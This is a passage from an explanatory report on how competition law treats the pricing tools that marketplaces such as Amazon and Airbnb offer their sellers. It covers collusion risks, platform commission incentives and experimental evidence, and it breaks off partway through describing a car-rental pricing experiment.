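# Competition policy on the pricing tools that online marketplaces give their sellers

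## Pricing tools on online marketplaces and the competition question

Online marketplaces such as Amazon, Airbnb and Turkey's Trendyol give their sellers pricing tools that suggest a price, change it automatically or, in some cases, set it outright. Many of these sellers are small businesses with no pricing staff. Competition authorities have taken an interest in the tools because the same software serves sellers who are supposed to compete with one another.

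A small shop might resell a branded running shoe on Amazon, where several other shops list the same shoe. If the shop has a Professional selling account, it can use Amazon's Automate Pricing tool at no extra charge. Price changes under an existing rule usually take effect in less than 15 minutes, according to Amazon's *Automate pricing*. The owner sets the tool to match the lowest price, with a minimum of $70, and no longer has to check rivals' prices. When a rival drops its price from $90 to $85, the shop matches it within 15 minutes. A buyer who arrives that afternoon finds two sellers at $85 instead of one. But the rival gave up $5 a pair and was the cheapest seller for only a few minutes. If it expects the same response next time, it has less reason to cut its price.

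The policy question is how far competition law should restrict tools that can both lower and raise prices. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* documents both effects in data from online sellers. Sellers who started using repricing tools cut their own prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by nearly 10%. Some suppliers of the tools then developed "resetting" strategies, which raise a seller's price at regular intervals in the hope that rivals will follow. When a seller with fewer than six serious competitors adopted one, market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. The resulting price cycles were still fairly rare in the data, so this increase is more a warning about what the tools can do than a description of the typical market.

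### Marketplaces, commissions and the Buy Box

A marketplace platform is a website or app on which independent sellers offer goods or services. The operator usually takes a commission, a share of the revenue from each sale. Amazon's commission is typically 15%, according to Zhao and Berman's *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), so the company keeps nearly $13 from the sale of an $85 pair of shoes. Independent sellers make over 60% of sales in Amazon's store, according to Amazon figures reported in PYMNTS's *Amazon Sellers Gain Sales and Cut Costs With AI Tools*. Amazon makes the remaining sales itself, so it supplies pricing software to firms it competes with.

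When several sellers list the same product, Amazon puts their offers on a single product page and selects one, known as the Buy Box and now officially called the Featured Offer, for the main purchase button. Most shoppers press the button without comparing the other offers, so a seller who loses the Buy Box remains on the site but sells little. Amazon does not publish its full formula for choosing the offer, but price is a major factor, and sellers do much of their repricing on Amazon to win the Buy Box. Airbnb has no equivalent because no two flats are the same product, and a host can charge slightly more than the neighbours without losing nearly all the bookings.

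### How much freedom the seller keeps

Pricing tools vary in how much of the decision they leave to the seller. A price recommendation leaves the most, because the seller may ignore it. Airbnb, for example, shows its hosts a suggested price for each night.

A repricing rule is an if-then instruction that the seller chooses and the software carries out. The Turkish marketplace Hepsiburada let its sellers choose to match the Buy Box price, stay below it or stay above it, according to the Turkish Competition Authority's *Investigation Conducted about D-Market Elektronik Hizmetler ve Ticaret AŞ (Hepsiburada) Concluded* (2024).

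With automatic pricing inside limits, the seller sets a range and the software chooses a price within it. Amazon's Automate Pricing can work this way. The seller sets a minimum and, optionally, a maximum, and picks an aim such as improving the chance of becoming the Featured Offer. The line between this and an ordinary repricing rule is blurred, because the same tool also accepts a plain instruction to match the lowest price. The two differ in how much judgement is left to the software, which needs almost none to match the lowest rival but has to work out what price would win the Featured Offer.

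Some platforms go further and set the price themselves, so the seller can only accept or decline the job. Webtaxi, a taxi-booking service in Luxembourg, used a single algorithm to calculate fares for all the drivers on its system.

Penalties, the last category, are unusual because sellers do not choose to use them. Under a price control mechanism, the seller is formally free to set any price, but the platform hides, demotes or removes offers it considers too expensive. Amazon has used such a mechanism in Germany. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports in *Practical Tips for Businesses* that Germany has prohibited a major online platform from using algorithmic price controls to influence what its sellers charge.

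A seller can be subject to more than one of these at once. Amazon's *What is Automate Pricing?* explains that the tool compares a seller's price with Amazon's own "high price limits", which draw on recent prices on and off Amazon. If the seller leaves the maximum blank, the tool keeps the price from rising significantly above those recent prices, so that the offer stays eligible for the Buy Box. The owner of the shoe shop may therefore think the tool is following the shop's own rule, when a ceiling set by Amazon also applies. It is hard to tell from the settings page alone whether a seller is "free" to set its own price, and a good deal of law depends on that question.

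All of these tools produce a single price that every buyer sees, whereas personalised prices vary with what a firm knows about each customer.

### How many sellers use them

The figures are patchy and do not all measure the same thing. For Amazon, Zhao and Berman (October 2025) used data from more than 2,000 search keywords to build an index of algorithm use by product category. The index helps compare categories, but it does not count sellers. They inferred use from the prices themselves, because a seller whose price moves closely with other prices over time is probably running software. The method is reasonable but rough. It will tend to miss tools that respond to stock or demand rather than to rivals' prices. It can also wrongly identify two shops as using repricing software when both are passing on the same cost increase from a shared wholesaler.

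Surveying sellers raises a different problem. In a poll that ran from December 2025 to January 2026, described in EcomCrew's *How Amazon Quietly Replaced Your Favorite Seller Tools*, 60% of Amazon sellers said they used no repricing software, up from 33% in 2021. Each answer counted for 3.3 percentage points, which implies about 30 respondents, all of them volunteers. Chance alone could move the result by some 18 points in either direction. The poll also asked about outside software, so a seller who relied on Amazon's free tool may well have answered "don't use one". EcomCrew thinks sellers are dropping paid tools because Amazon's built-in ones now do the basic work. If so, sellers are still automating their prices, but control over the automation is moving from many separate suppliers to the company that runs the marketplace. That would matter a great deal for competition policy, but a poll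 of about 30 volunteers is too small and self-selected to establish it.

Surveys about artificial intelligence are not a good measure of how many sellers automate their pricing, because a simple rule such as matching the lowest rival's price involves no AI. In the 2026 survey reported in Marketplace Pulse's *How Marketplace Sellers Are Using AI*, 83.4% of marketplace sellers used AI somewhere in their business, mostly to write listings (63.5%) and to make images and video (49.2%), with pricing well behind. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, describe simple pricing rules as far more common in online retail than learning systems, so many sellers could be automating their prices even if few use AI to do it.

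There is a better survey of the wider economy, though it does not focus on marketplace sellers. The Bank of England asked more than 1,600 British firms about their pricing between November 2025 and January 2026. *This time it's personal* (Lombardelli and Patel, 2026) reports that 21% of firms in consumer-facing sectors used algorithms to adjust prices to demand, capacity or competitors' prices, and 31% expected to do so within a year. These sectors include hotels and leisure as well as shops.

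By April 2024, *Pricing algorithms out of the box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2024) had identified 185 repricing tools from 130 firms. Some cost only a few dozen euros a month, so cost is clearly no longer much of an obstacle for sellers. The count excludes products that only suggest a price, so the full range on sale was wider. Canada's Competition Bureau reported in *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (2025) that more than 60 companies offered algorithmic pricing services in Canada. Neither figure measures how many sellers use these services.

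Policy documents still often quote the European Commission's 2017 e-commerce inquiry, which found that a majority of online firms tracked competitors' prices and that two-thirds of those used pricing software. These findings are useful as history, but they predate much of the present market and should not be used as a current estimate. The same applies to a 2015 estimate that repricers set roughly 30% of prices on Amazon's American marketplace. Calzolari and Hanspach, who cite it, expected the share to have risen considerably since.

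### Competitive prices and collusion

Whether a pricing tool harms buyers depends on what they would have paid without it. Economists use two benchmarks. The competitive price results when each seller maximises its own profit, taking rivals' prices as given. The joint-profit price is what a single owner of all the shops would charge to maximise their combined profit.

Hillenbrand and colleagues built an experimental market small enough to show both. Two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to make. Each charges a whole number from 2 to 10, and in every round one unit sells, at the lower of the two prices. If the prices are equal, chance decides who makes the sale. Suppose both charge 10. Each then expects to earn 5 a round on average, but a seller who drops to 9 earns 9 for certain. The same temptation exists at every shared price down to 3, where each expects 1.5 and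 could have 2 by undercutting. Only at 2 does it disappear, so 2 is the competitive price. The joint-profit price is 10, at which the pair together earn five times as much. (In most real markets buyers drift away as prices rise, so the joint-profit price is some way below the most that anyone would pay.)

Sellers engage in explicit collusion, as in an ordinary cartel, when they agree in a meeting or by email to charge more than the competitive price. Collusion is tacit when prices stay above the competitive level without any agreement, because each seller expects rivals to respond to a price cut.

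The experimental market shows why that expectation can be enough. Suppose both sellers charge 10 and each knows that the other will match any cut one round later. A seller who drops to 9 earns 9 in the first round instead of an expected 5, a gain of 4. After that, both charge 9 and each expects 4.5 a round, half a unit less than before. Eight such rounds cancel the gain, and every further round adds a loss. The matches in the experiment lasted 50 rounds, so a seller who thinks ahead leaves the price at 10. The calculation depends on how quickly the rival matches the cut. A shop whose rivals check prices weekly gets a week of extra sales from a cut, while the shoe seller's rival on Amazon got less than 15 minutes.

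Some economists and lawyers think the focus on collusion is too narrow. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that pricing algorithms can raise prices in competitive markets without any collusion, and that one firm with a superior algorithm can start the process. If they are right, an authority that looks only for coordination will miss part of the harm.

### The two legal routes

A buyer who pays 10 is equally badly off whether the sellers agreed on that price or reached it without an agreement, but courts treat the two cases very differently.

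The first legal route is the ban on anticompetitive agreements. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements between firms and concerted practices, meaning knowing coordination that falls short of an agreement. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Under either law, an authority must show that at least two parties acted together. European law allows an efficiency defence if the restriction's benefits outweigh its harm, consumers get a fair share of those benefits, and the restriction goes no further than necessary and leaves some competition in place.

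Tacit collusion on its own normally falls outside this ban because the sellers have not agreed to anything. Each draws its own conclusions from public prices, and the European Court of Justice has long accepted that firms may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do or are likely to do. Similar prices prove coordination only where coordination is the one plausible explanation. American courts also require more than parallel pricing. The rule also has a practical basis, because a shopkeeper who declines to start a price war is behaving sensibly, and it is hard to say what a judge should order instead. Ordering the shopkeeper to ignore rivals' prices would be absurd, and ordering lower prices would make the court a price regulator.

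That tolerance was easier to defend when tacit collusion seemed rare. The Competition Bureau lists conditions that favour coordination, including similar products, transparent prices, frequent interaction, few firms and high barriers to entry. A marketplace that groups offers for an identical shoe on one page provides the first two, and automatic repricing provides the third. The remaining protections are the number of sellers and how easily new ones can join. Both may be considerable on a large marketplace, but they vary by product.

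A platform's tool can also supply the link between sellers that tacit collusion lacks. Lawyers call an arrangement hub-and-spoke when competitors (the spokes) coordinate through a common partner (the hub), without necessarily dealing with each other. The case for finding one is generally stronger when sellers have less freedom to set their own prices. A shop that decides alone to match the lowest price looks like a firm adapting to its rivals. Drivers who all join a service knowing that it will set one fare for everybody are much closer to having accepted a common price. Price recommendations are harder to classify because much depends on what the sellers knew about each other's use of them and how often they followed them.

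The second route is Article 102 of the same treaty, which prohibits a firm from abusing a dominant position. It requires no agreement, so it can reach a platform that acts alone. It also suits penalties better than Article 101 does, because a seller whose offer disappears for being too expensive has agreed to little. The German authority reportedly treated the price controls as an abuse of dominance. However, an authority must first prove that the firm is dominant and then that it abused its position, since dominance alone is lawful. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, on monopolisation, is the nearest American equivalent.

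Neither route fits well when many small sellers independently choose matching rules and prices settle at a high level, because the sellers have made no agreement with each other and none of them is dominant. If the platform offered the rules, an authority can at least examine the platform's part in the outcome, but it may have nobody to bring a case against if the sellers bought their repricers from a dozen different suppliers.

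## How a pricing tool arrives at a price and whose interest it serves

An authority examining a platform's part in its sellers' prices needs to know what the pricing tool is designed to achieve and who chose that goal. Airbnb's Smart Pricing predicts how likely a night is to sell and calculates a price from that prediction, while Amazon's Automate Pricing follows an instruction the seller picks from a short menu. Both companies earn a percentage of their sellers' revenue, so their interest in prices only partly matches the sellers' own.

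### Smart Pricing: from a prediction to a price

Airbnb's first pricing tool, Price Tips, appeared in June 2015. It suggested a price for each night, and the host had to accept the suggestions by hand. That was "more work than our hosts wanted to take on", an Airbnb product manager told Fortune (2015) when the company launched Smart Pricing that November. Smart Pricing applies the suggestions automatically. The two tools share one machine-learning model, according to Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*. (Two of the four authors worked at Airbnb.)

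*Customized regression model for Airbnb dynamic pricing* (Ye, Qian and colleagues, 2018), by Airbnb's pricing team, is the fullest public description of the model. The model first estimates the chance that somebody will book a given home on a given night. For this step, Airbnb trains a separate model for each local market using gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The inputs describe the home (its size, location, amenities, reviews and current price), the date (the season, the day of the week and the days left until check-in) and the local market (how many homes nearby are free, and how often people view them or contact the hosts).

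Because price is one of the inputs, Airbnb can enter several prices for the same night and estimate the chance of a booking at each. Suppose the estimates are 80% at $80, 70% at $100 and 50% at $120. Multiplying each price by its chance gives expected revenue of $64, $70 and $60, so $100 looks best. In Airbnb's live tests, this method often failed to raise hosts' revenue. No two homes are alike, demand shifts from date to date, and hosts follow only some of the suggestions, so the company cannot freely experiment with their prices. Small errors in the estimates also matter. If the true chance at $120 were 60%, expected revenue at that price would be $72, and the tool would have recommended the wrong price.

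Airbnb therefore added a second calculation. It multiplies the price the host has put in the calendar by a factor that depends on the estimated chance of a booking and a separate score for local demand. For each home, Airbnb estimates how sharply the price should react and at what point the tool should leave it unchanged.

The company trains this part on whether past nights sold, because nobody knows what the right price for those nights was. If a guest booked a night at $100, the right price was probably $100 or somewhat more, and if the night stayed empty, it was probably $100 or somewhat less. Ye and colleagues turn each case into a range, count any suggestion inside the range as correct, and measure the error of any other suggestion by its distance from the nearest end. A suggestion of $90 would be $10 too low for the booked night but might count as correct for the empty one.

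Further adjustments reflect special events and the host's goals. Fortune reported that at launch, hosts had to say whether they rented frequently or infrequently, and the answer affected the price. The tool applies the host's minimum and maximum last. For example, a host in Maine, commenting on *How Smart Pricing Works*, an older post by Airbnb community manager Lizzie, reported setting a minimum of $425 and accepting Airbnb's recommended maximum of $1,084. The calendar stayed at $425 until early May, then rose to between $490 and $530 for the summer. Hosts can also override the price for single dates, and Airbnb warns in *What is Smart Pricing?* (2023) that a discount or promotion can take the price below the minimum.

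Airbnb has described the aim of its pricing tool in different ways. Lizzie told hosts that the goal was to increase their chance of getting booked. A New Zealand version of Airbnb's *What is Smart Pricing?* gives the goal as the highest earnings over all available nights. Holtz and colleagues write that the suggestions serve each host's own objectives and do not try to plan for the whole market. These aims call for different prices. Charging very little gives a host the best chance of filling a night, but earnings peak at a higher price, and profit at a higher one still, because an empty night saves the host the cleaning and laundry. The published inputs do not include the host's costs, so hosts must rely mainly on the minimum price to avoid unprofitable bookings.

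On 30 September 2026 Airbnb (2026) announced a "dynamic pricing" tool that recommends a price range and, if the host turns it on with one tap, sets nightly prices automatically. Hosts can still change the range, but the recommendation is important because those who accept it let Airbnb propose their minimum price too. The rollout began in October, and Airbnb has not disclosed which signals the tool uses, according to *Airbnb Fall 2026 Product Update* (Ellison, 2026). In August its chief executive, Brian Chesky, had named some broad categories when describing a new pricing model: hotel prices, Airbnb prices, local events and how far ahead people book. *Airbnb Is Building Its Own AI Pricing Model* (Wahi, 2026) reports those remarks and notes that the company had published nothing on how it would calculate the recommendations.

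### Automate Pricing: four rules and their reference prices

Each rule in Amazon's tool compares the seller's price or sales with something Amazon can observe, so the tool doesn't need to estimate what buyers would pay. Gürkaynak, Gündüz and colleagues, Istanbul lawyers writing about the Turkish authority's decision on the tool, list four types of rule. In the table, the shoe shop from the previous section faces a Buy Box price of $85, a slower seller on Amazon at $82 and a price of $79 on another website.

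| Rule | What it compares with | What the seller can choose | Result for the shoe shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive Featured Offer | The current Buy Box price | Match, go below or stay above | $85 if it matches |
| Competitive Lowest Price | The lowest price on Amazon | Match, go below or stay above | $82 if it matches |
| Competitive External Price | The lowest price found outside Amazon | Match or go below | $79 if it matches |
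| Based on sales units | The shop's own sales | How many units to sell in a given period | A cut if sales are too slow |

The first two rules can give different prices because the Buy Box does not always go to the cheapest offer. Amazon also considers stock, delivery and the seller's reliability. A seller that matches the Buy Box price may charge more than the lowest price on the page, and may still lose the Buy Box to a seller with faster delivery.

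Smaller settings also affect the price. *Create a Pricing Rule*, a third-party copy of Amazon's help text, explains that a seller who wants to stay above or below the reference price must choose a gap of at least $0.10 or 1%. It also describes filters that limit the comparison to sellers who use the same delivery method, or to those whose ratings are close to the shop's own or better. If a filter excludes the slow seller at $82, the "lowest price" becomes $85. Each product can follow only one rule at a time.

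The seller chooses the tool's aim from options that Amazon sets. Amazon's *Manage automated pricing rules with SP-API*, a guide for software developers, shows a ready-made "Competitive price rule by Amazon" alongside the rules that sellers write themselves. The external rule cannot be set to stay above the outside price, and the ceiling that Amazon applies when the seller leaves the maximum blank can only hold the price down. Other rules do let a seller stay above a rival's price, but overall the options favour low prices, at least compared with other shops. When the Turkish authority cleared the tool in 2025, it gave weight to the fact that the tool follows fixed rules and does not learn.

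### What a commission gives the platform reason to want

A seller who pays a commission keeps a share φ of the price. If each sale costs the seller c, and D(p) is the number of sales at price p, the seller's profit is (φp − c)D(p). The platform takes a share of every seller's revenue, so it earns most when the total of pD(p) across all sellers is highest. It doesn't pay the sellers' costs, so it has no direct reason to consider them. *Algorithm Design Meets Information Design* (Hickok, 2024) bases a model of price recommendations on this difference between the seller's and the platform's objectives.

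If C = c/φ, the seller's profit is φ(p − C)D(p), so the seller sets the same price as a shop that pays no commission but has the higher cost C. Airbnb hosts had to do the same arithmetic in 2026, when the company moved its remaining American hosts to a single 15.5% fee. Ellison (2026), in *The Airbnb Fee Change Lands September 15*, calculated that a host who wants to receive $200 for a night has to charge $200/0.845, or $236.69.

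Suppose two sellers each pay a 15% commission and sell 100 − 2p + r units, where p is the seller's own price and r is the rival's. A seller that raises its price by 1 loses two sales, one of them to the rival. A seller that takes r as given earns the most when 4p = 100 + 2C + r. If both sellers do this, both charge (100 + 2C)/3, which is the competitive price.

If both sellers charge the same price p, each sells 100 − p units, and their combined profit is highest at p = (100 + C)/2, the joint-profit price. The platform wants each seller's revenue, p(100 − p), to be as high as possible, which happens at p = 50 regardless of C.

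| | Each sale costs 5 | Each sale costs 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | 37 | 65 |
| Joint-profit price | 53 | 74 |
| Platform's preferred price | 50 | 50 |
| Each seller's profit at the competitive price | 1,673 | 529 |
| Each seller's profit at the platform's preferred price | 1,875 | 125 |

When a sale costs the seller 5, the platform would like prices well above the competitive level, which would benefit sellers too, at buyers' expense. When a sale costs 40, the platform would like a price cut that helps buyers but removes three-quarters of the sellers' profit. The platform's preference switches from higher to lower prices at a cost of 21.25, where the competitive price is exactly 50. On commission alone, a platform therefore has more reason to want high prices for things that are cheap to supply, such as a spare room that would otherwise stand empty, than for goods such as resold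 shoes, whose wholesale cost makes up much of the price.

Recommending a price of 50 does not ensure that sellers charge it. In the low-cost case, a seller whose rival follows the recommendation can earn 2,030 instead of 1,875 by charging about 40. Sellers who understand their market would therefore ignore the recommendation unless something else made them follow it.

A tool built to raise each seller's own revenue would lead to a different price. It would ignore costs, as the platform does, but it would count a customer won from the rival as a gain. Both sellers would end up charging 33, below the competitive price in either case. After commission, a seller would receive 28 per sale, a loss of 12 if the sale costs 40. That seller would need to set a minimum price of at least 47 to break even.

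The whole difference between 33 and 50 comes from customers whom the sellers take from each other, and Airbnb has tried to measure this kind of effect. In one experiment, it raised the fee that guests paid on some homes and lowered it on others. When homes were assigned to the two groups individually, the higher-fee homes lost bookings. Holtz and colleagues compared this with a version that assigned clusters of similar homes together, and estimated that about a third of the apparent loss came from homes in the test affecting one another, for instance when a guest switched from a more expensive home to a cheaper one. A second experiment, with an algorithm that suggested higher prices on average, was too small to settle the same question.

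To improve the tools, Airbnb staff continue to measure how sensitive guests are to price, as *Understanding Guest Preferences and Optimizing Two-sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes. The company could probably estimate both the price that would suit an individual host and the price that would suit the marketplace as a whole, but outsiders cannot check which of the two it uses.

### What the example leaves out

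Few platforms charge only a percentage commission. If the platform in the example also earned a fee of 3 on every sale, it would care more about volume, and its preferred price would fall from 50 to 40. Sellers with a cost of 5 would treat the fee as an extra cost, so the competitive price would rise from 37 to almost 40 and the conflict would nearly disappear. Costs that the platform bears on each sale raise its preferred price. Airbnb lists payment processing and customer service among the costs its fees help cover, and a cost of 1.5 per sale would raise the preferred price in the example from 50 to 55.

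Advertising can reverse the high-cost result. Sellers will bid more for a prominent position when each sale earns them more. If they spent half their profit on these bids, the platform's preferred price at a cost of 40 would be about 67, slightly above the competitive price of 65. The half is an arbitrary assumption, but the example shows that advertising income gives a platform some interest in its sellers' margins. This applies more to Amazon than to Airbnb, which, according to Wahi, does not sell advertising slots.

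A platform has a much stronger reason to want its independent sellers to charge more when it also competes with them, as Amazon does through its retail arm. Suppose Amazon is one of the two sellers, both charge 37 and each sale costs the seller 5. If the independent seller raises its price by 1, it loses two sales, and Amazon loses about 5.60 in commission on each. But one of the two buyers switches to Amazon's own offer, and Amazon makes 32 on that sale.

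Competition between platforms is the main force that lowers the price a platform prefers. Suppose that adding 1 to a price also drove one more buyer to another website, so that each seller's demand became 100 − 3p + r. At a cost of 5, the platform's preferred price would be 25 and the competitive price about 23.5, a much smaller gap than the earlier one between 50 and 37. A platform that wants buyers to keep returning also has reason to accept less commission now. If a low-priced first purchase brings a buyer back, the future commission works like the fee per sale and lowers the price the platform would choose today.

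Airbnb's statements to investors fit this account better than they fit the model based on commission alone. On the August 2026 earnings call, its finance chief, Ellie Mertz, said that in many cases "we encourage our hosts to bring their prices down", and that in some cases the company wants to make sure hosts are not charging too little. Mertz also linked the single fee to keeping Airbnb's prices competitive with other platforms. Wahi, who quotes the remarks, writes for a site owned by PriceLabs, which sells competing pricing software.

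Airbnb may advise hosts to cut prices because it faces competition from hotels and other booking sites, or because many hosts charge too much. The model assumes that sellers already know their best price, but a host who has overestimated demand gains from a lower one, and so does Airbnb. The advice is less welcome to a host with high costs. One host complained under Lizzie's post that Airbnb kept suggesting $30 to $40 a night for a room that normally cost $80 to $90, and said the lower rate would not be worth the work. Encouraging lower prices could therefore help some hosts and hurt others, and Airbnb does not see the costs that distinguish them.

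### A simulation of Smart Pricing run for the platform

Hanazawa (2025), in *Welfare Effects of Self-Preferencing by a Platform*, simulated what would happen in Tokyo if Smart Pricing maximised Airbnb's total commission instead of each host's revenue. "Self-preferencing" here refers only to this change of aim, though the term usually means that a platform ranks its own products above those of its rivals. Hanazawa does not test whether hosts who use the tool appear higher in search results, which is still an open question. In a test that Wahi describes, Airbnb offered selected hosts a higher ranking in return for a 20% discount, but the offer rewarded a low price regardless of how the host had set it.

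Hanazawa collected prices, vacancies and ratings from Airbnb and Booking.com for Tokyo's 23 wards between May and July 2024. Hanazawa treated each ward on each day as a separate market, with about seven competing firms on average, estimated how guests weigh price against other features, and calculated the prices that would result under each aim. The data did not show who used Smart Pricing, so Hanazawa counted a host as a user if the home was in the cheaper price groups and its price changed daily. By this measure, 16.7% of hosts were users. That figure is plausible, since the share was 22% in two earlier datasets that recorded actual use, but the method would also count hosts who priced a cheap home with another company's software.

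It was also unclear whether hotels and Airbnb hosts in Tokyo compete, so Hanazawa ran the simulation once assuming they do and once assuming they don't. Consumer surplus in the table is the difference between what guests were willing to pay and what they paid.

| Average change if the tool maximised Airbnb's commission | Hotels compete with hosts | Hosts compete only with each other |
|---|---|---|
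| Airbnb's commission revenue | +37.7% | +50.2% |
| Prices of hosts using the tool | +1.5% | +132.4% |
| Prices of other hosts | +13.1% | −1.9% |
| Profits of hosts using the tool | +6.5% | −41.4% |
| Consumer surplus | −5.1% | −11.9% |

With hotels included, total welfare (consumer surplus plus the firms' profits) fell by 5.1%. Hanazawa scales this up to about 968 million yen a year, or 14.9% of estimated spending on vacation rentals in Tokyo in 2023.

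In both versions, Airbnb would gain and guests would lose, but the sizes of these effects are much less certain. Prices for users of the tool either rise by 1.5% or more than double, depending on an assumption about hotels that the data are not enough to confirm or reject. The estimated cost of supplying a night is negative on average, at around minus 8,000 yen for hosts who do not use the tool, as if they would pay guests to stay. Hanazawa acknowledges that this is counterintuitive and attributes it to the assumption of constant costs. In the version with hotels, commission revenue rises by 38% while hosts' prices rise by 1.5% and 13%, which is odd because higher prices normally reduce bookings. A few markets with extreme changes could produce this result, but then the average would be a poor guide to a typical ward.

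The study's design also partly explains the direction of the result. Airbnb cannot see hosts' costs, so the simulated tool ignores them in both scenarios. In terms of the two-seller example, the study compares 33 with 50 but never 65 with 50, the case in which a platform pushes a high-cost seller's price too low. It also leaves out any benefit from better forecasts or from the time that hosts save. The model's 3% host commission is out of date, since many hosts now pay 15.5%, but this matters less because a platform that maximises total revenue prefers the same prices at either rate.

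Hanazawa also treats the decision to use Smart Pricing as fixed, so in the version without hotels, the hosts who use it keep it on even though they lose two-fifths of their profit. Real hosts can turn it off at any time, and if enough of them did, Airbnb would lose much of the extra commission.

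## What sellers and buyers gain from better pricing

Many small sellers set prices badly, and a good pricing tool can raise their earnings while lowering what buyers pay. The strongest evidence comes from a car-rental marketplace that tested its tool in a randomised experiment. With the tool, owners who stayed on the platform earned about 50% more, and renters paid less per hour. Owners who could adjust the platform's price earned nearly as much as those who couldn't, and fewer of them left. This comparison matters under European competition law, where the efficiency defence protects a restriction only if it goes no further than necessary.

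### Sellers without data or time

A hotel chain employs people to forecast demand, but a host with one flat has little booking data to learn from and often little time. *Pricing Frictions and Platform Remedies* (Huang, 2021) examined 18,054 Airbnb listings in San Francisco from 2015 to 2020. The median listing had only four different prices in a year. It charged less than 0.4% extra in summer, and its price in the last month before a stay was 2% below the initial price, even though little time was left to sell the night.

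Airbnb's pricing calendar was part of the problem, because hosts could set a base price and a weekend price but had to enter most other changes by hand. In early 2019 Airbnb added an automatic last-minute discount, which let Huang distinguish hosts who found price changes tedious from hosts who found pricing too difficult. Some hosts began discounting, but most did not, even though the software would have changed prices for them. Huang estimates that about 15% of listings had fully flexible prices, 35% had hosts who could plan price changes but found them too much work to make often, and the remaining half had hosts who did not plan around the time left before check-in. Some hosts in the last group may have missed the new feature or disliked last-minute guests.

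Hosts can hire a management company, which typically charges 12% to 40% of revenue, or use independent pricing software for about 1%. A free tool from the platform saves that money and gives newcomers some of the pricing skill that professional sellers already have. In San Francisco, hosts with several listings varied their prices more than hosts with a single, similar home. Such tools plausibly make entry easier, but Huang's data do not test this directly.

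### Filling quiet nights

If a host sets the price too high on a quiet date, the room goes to waste, because the host can't sell that night later the way a shop can sell an unsold pair of shoes next week.

Suppose half of a host's nights are quiet and half are busy. At price p, the host gets 20 − p bookings per hundred quiet nights and 100 − p per hundred busy nights, and hosting costs nothing. A host who cannot tell the two apart in advance must charge one price for both. The best price is 50, which earns 2,500 per hundred busy nights and nothing on quiet nights, an average of 1,250. Any price of 20 or less would earn an average of at most 800. At a price of 50, consumer surplus is 1,250 per hundred busy nights and zero on quiet nights, an average of 625.

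With a forecast, the host charges 10 on quiet nights and still 50 on busy ones. A hundred quiet nights now bring ten bookings, revenue of 100 and consumer surplus of 50. Average revenue rises to 1,300 and average consumer surplus to 650. Nobody pays more than before, and the platform collects commission on the extra bookings. Buyers gain here because the single price was too high for anyone to book on quiet nights. If a single price would have attracted bookings on both kinds of night, the same information can leave buyers worse off.

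The result also changes if hosting has a cost. Suppose each booking costs the host 15 in cleaning and time, and ignore the commission.

| Each booking costs the host 15 | Host sets prices, no forecast | Host sets prices with a forecast | Tool maximises revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price on quiet nights | 57.50 | 17.50 | 10 |
| Price on busy nights | 57.50 | 57.50 | 50 |
| Host's average profit | 903 | 906 | 850 |
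| Average consumer surplus | 452 | 453 | 650 |

The tool has the same forecast as the host in the middle column, but it leaves out the cost of 15 per booking and so loses 5 on every quiet-night booking. Guests do much better with the tool, but the host would have earned more with no forecast at all. A minimum price of 17.50 would stop the losses on quiet nights but raise the host's profit only to 878, because the tool would still charge too little on busy nights.

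Hosts who follow demand can also charge more. In one of Huang's illustrations, the ideal price for a typical night starts at about $110 and falls as check-in approaches, while prices for the most popular nights climb above $200 in the final month. Guests who can choose a quiet date benefit most, and those who must travel on a busy weekend may pay more than they would at a flat rate.

### Who gained in the San Francisco simulations

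Huang estimated that an extra night costs the median San Francisco host about $38, including the host's time, and the average host $60. Smart Pricing does not account for these costs. Huang's *Tweaking the pricing algorithm* (2021) compares renting a room for three nights at $150 with renting it for two nights at $200. Three nights bring in $450 and two bring in $400, so a platform paid by commission earns more from three. The host is better off with two only if the extra night costs more than $50, as it does for some San Francisco hosts but not the median one.

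Huang then simulated three remedies. In the first, the platform sets every price to maximise each seller's revenue, much as Smart Pricing aims to do, but sellers cannot refuse. In the second, sellers still set their prices and can change them effortlessly. In the third, the platform announces how prices will move across dates and as check-in approaches, and each seller picks a base price for the quarter. For example, the platform might add 30% for a holiday weekend, and the seller would decide whether the base price is $100 or $140.

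| Change from the market as it was | Platform sets all prices | Easier price changes | Platform sets the pattern, seller sets the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median seller's price in the last month before a stay | −26% | −3% | −11% |
| Median seller's profit | −8% | +1% | +3% |
| Share of sellers who gain | 31% | 40% | 62% |
| Share of sellers who lose | 56% | 0% | 9% |
| Consumer surplus | +47% | +3% | +18% |
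| Platform's revenue | +1.7% | +0.8% | +2.5% |

Making prices easier to change achieves little because many hosts would still not know what to charge. Dividing the pricing decision between the platform and hosts works much better, and comes close to the outcome without pricing frictions, in which consumer surplus would be 14% higher than it actually was. It also earns the platform slightly more than full control over prices would, partly because hardly any hosts leave. If the platform had full control, 8% of hosts would lose money and exit.

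The less restrictive tool is therefore better for sellers and the platform. Buyers do best under full platform control, at least in the short run, because the prices do not reflect the cost of hosting. An authority that looked only at buyers' immediate gains would favour full control, even though it leaves most sellers worse off. Buyers could still gain substantially if sellers gave up less control, though by less than the full 47%.

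The percentages are less exact than they look because Huang saw each listing only about once a month and had to estimate some prices and bookings in between. Huang also assumes that the platform will not help sellers collude, so the study measures the benefits of better pricing but does not test the main competition concern. In the divided design, the platform copies the pattern of prices that sellers without frictions would choose, but a real platform might choose a pattern that benefits the platform instead.

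### A field experiment with rental cars

*The Limits of Centralized Pricing in Online Marketplaces* (Filippas, Jagabathula and Sundararajan, 2021) describes how a marketplace for renting out private cars tested a similar choice on real sellers. About 65% of the cars had been rented for less than 30% of the hours their owners offered, and about 70% of owners changed their price once a month or less. The platform suspected that poor pricing was leaving cars idle.

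The platform randomly divided 1,218 owners into three groups for about two months. Owners in the largest group kept setting their own prices. In a second group, of roughly 160 owners, the platform set the price outright. In a third group of the same size, it set a price that owners could raise or lower by up to 30%.

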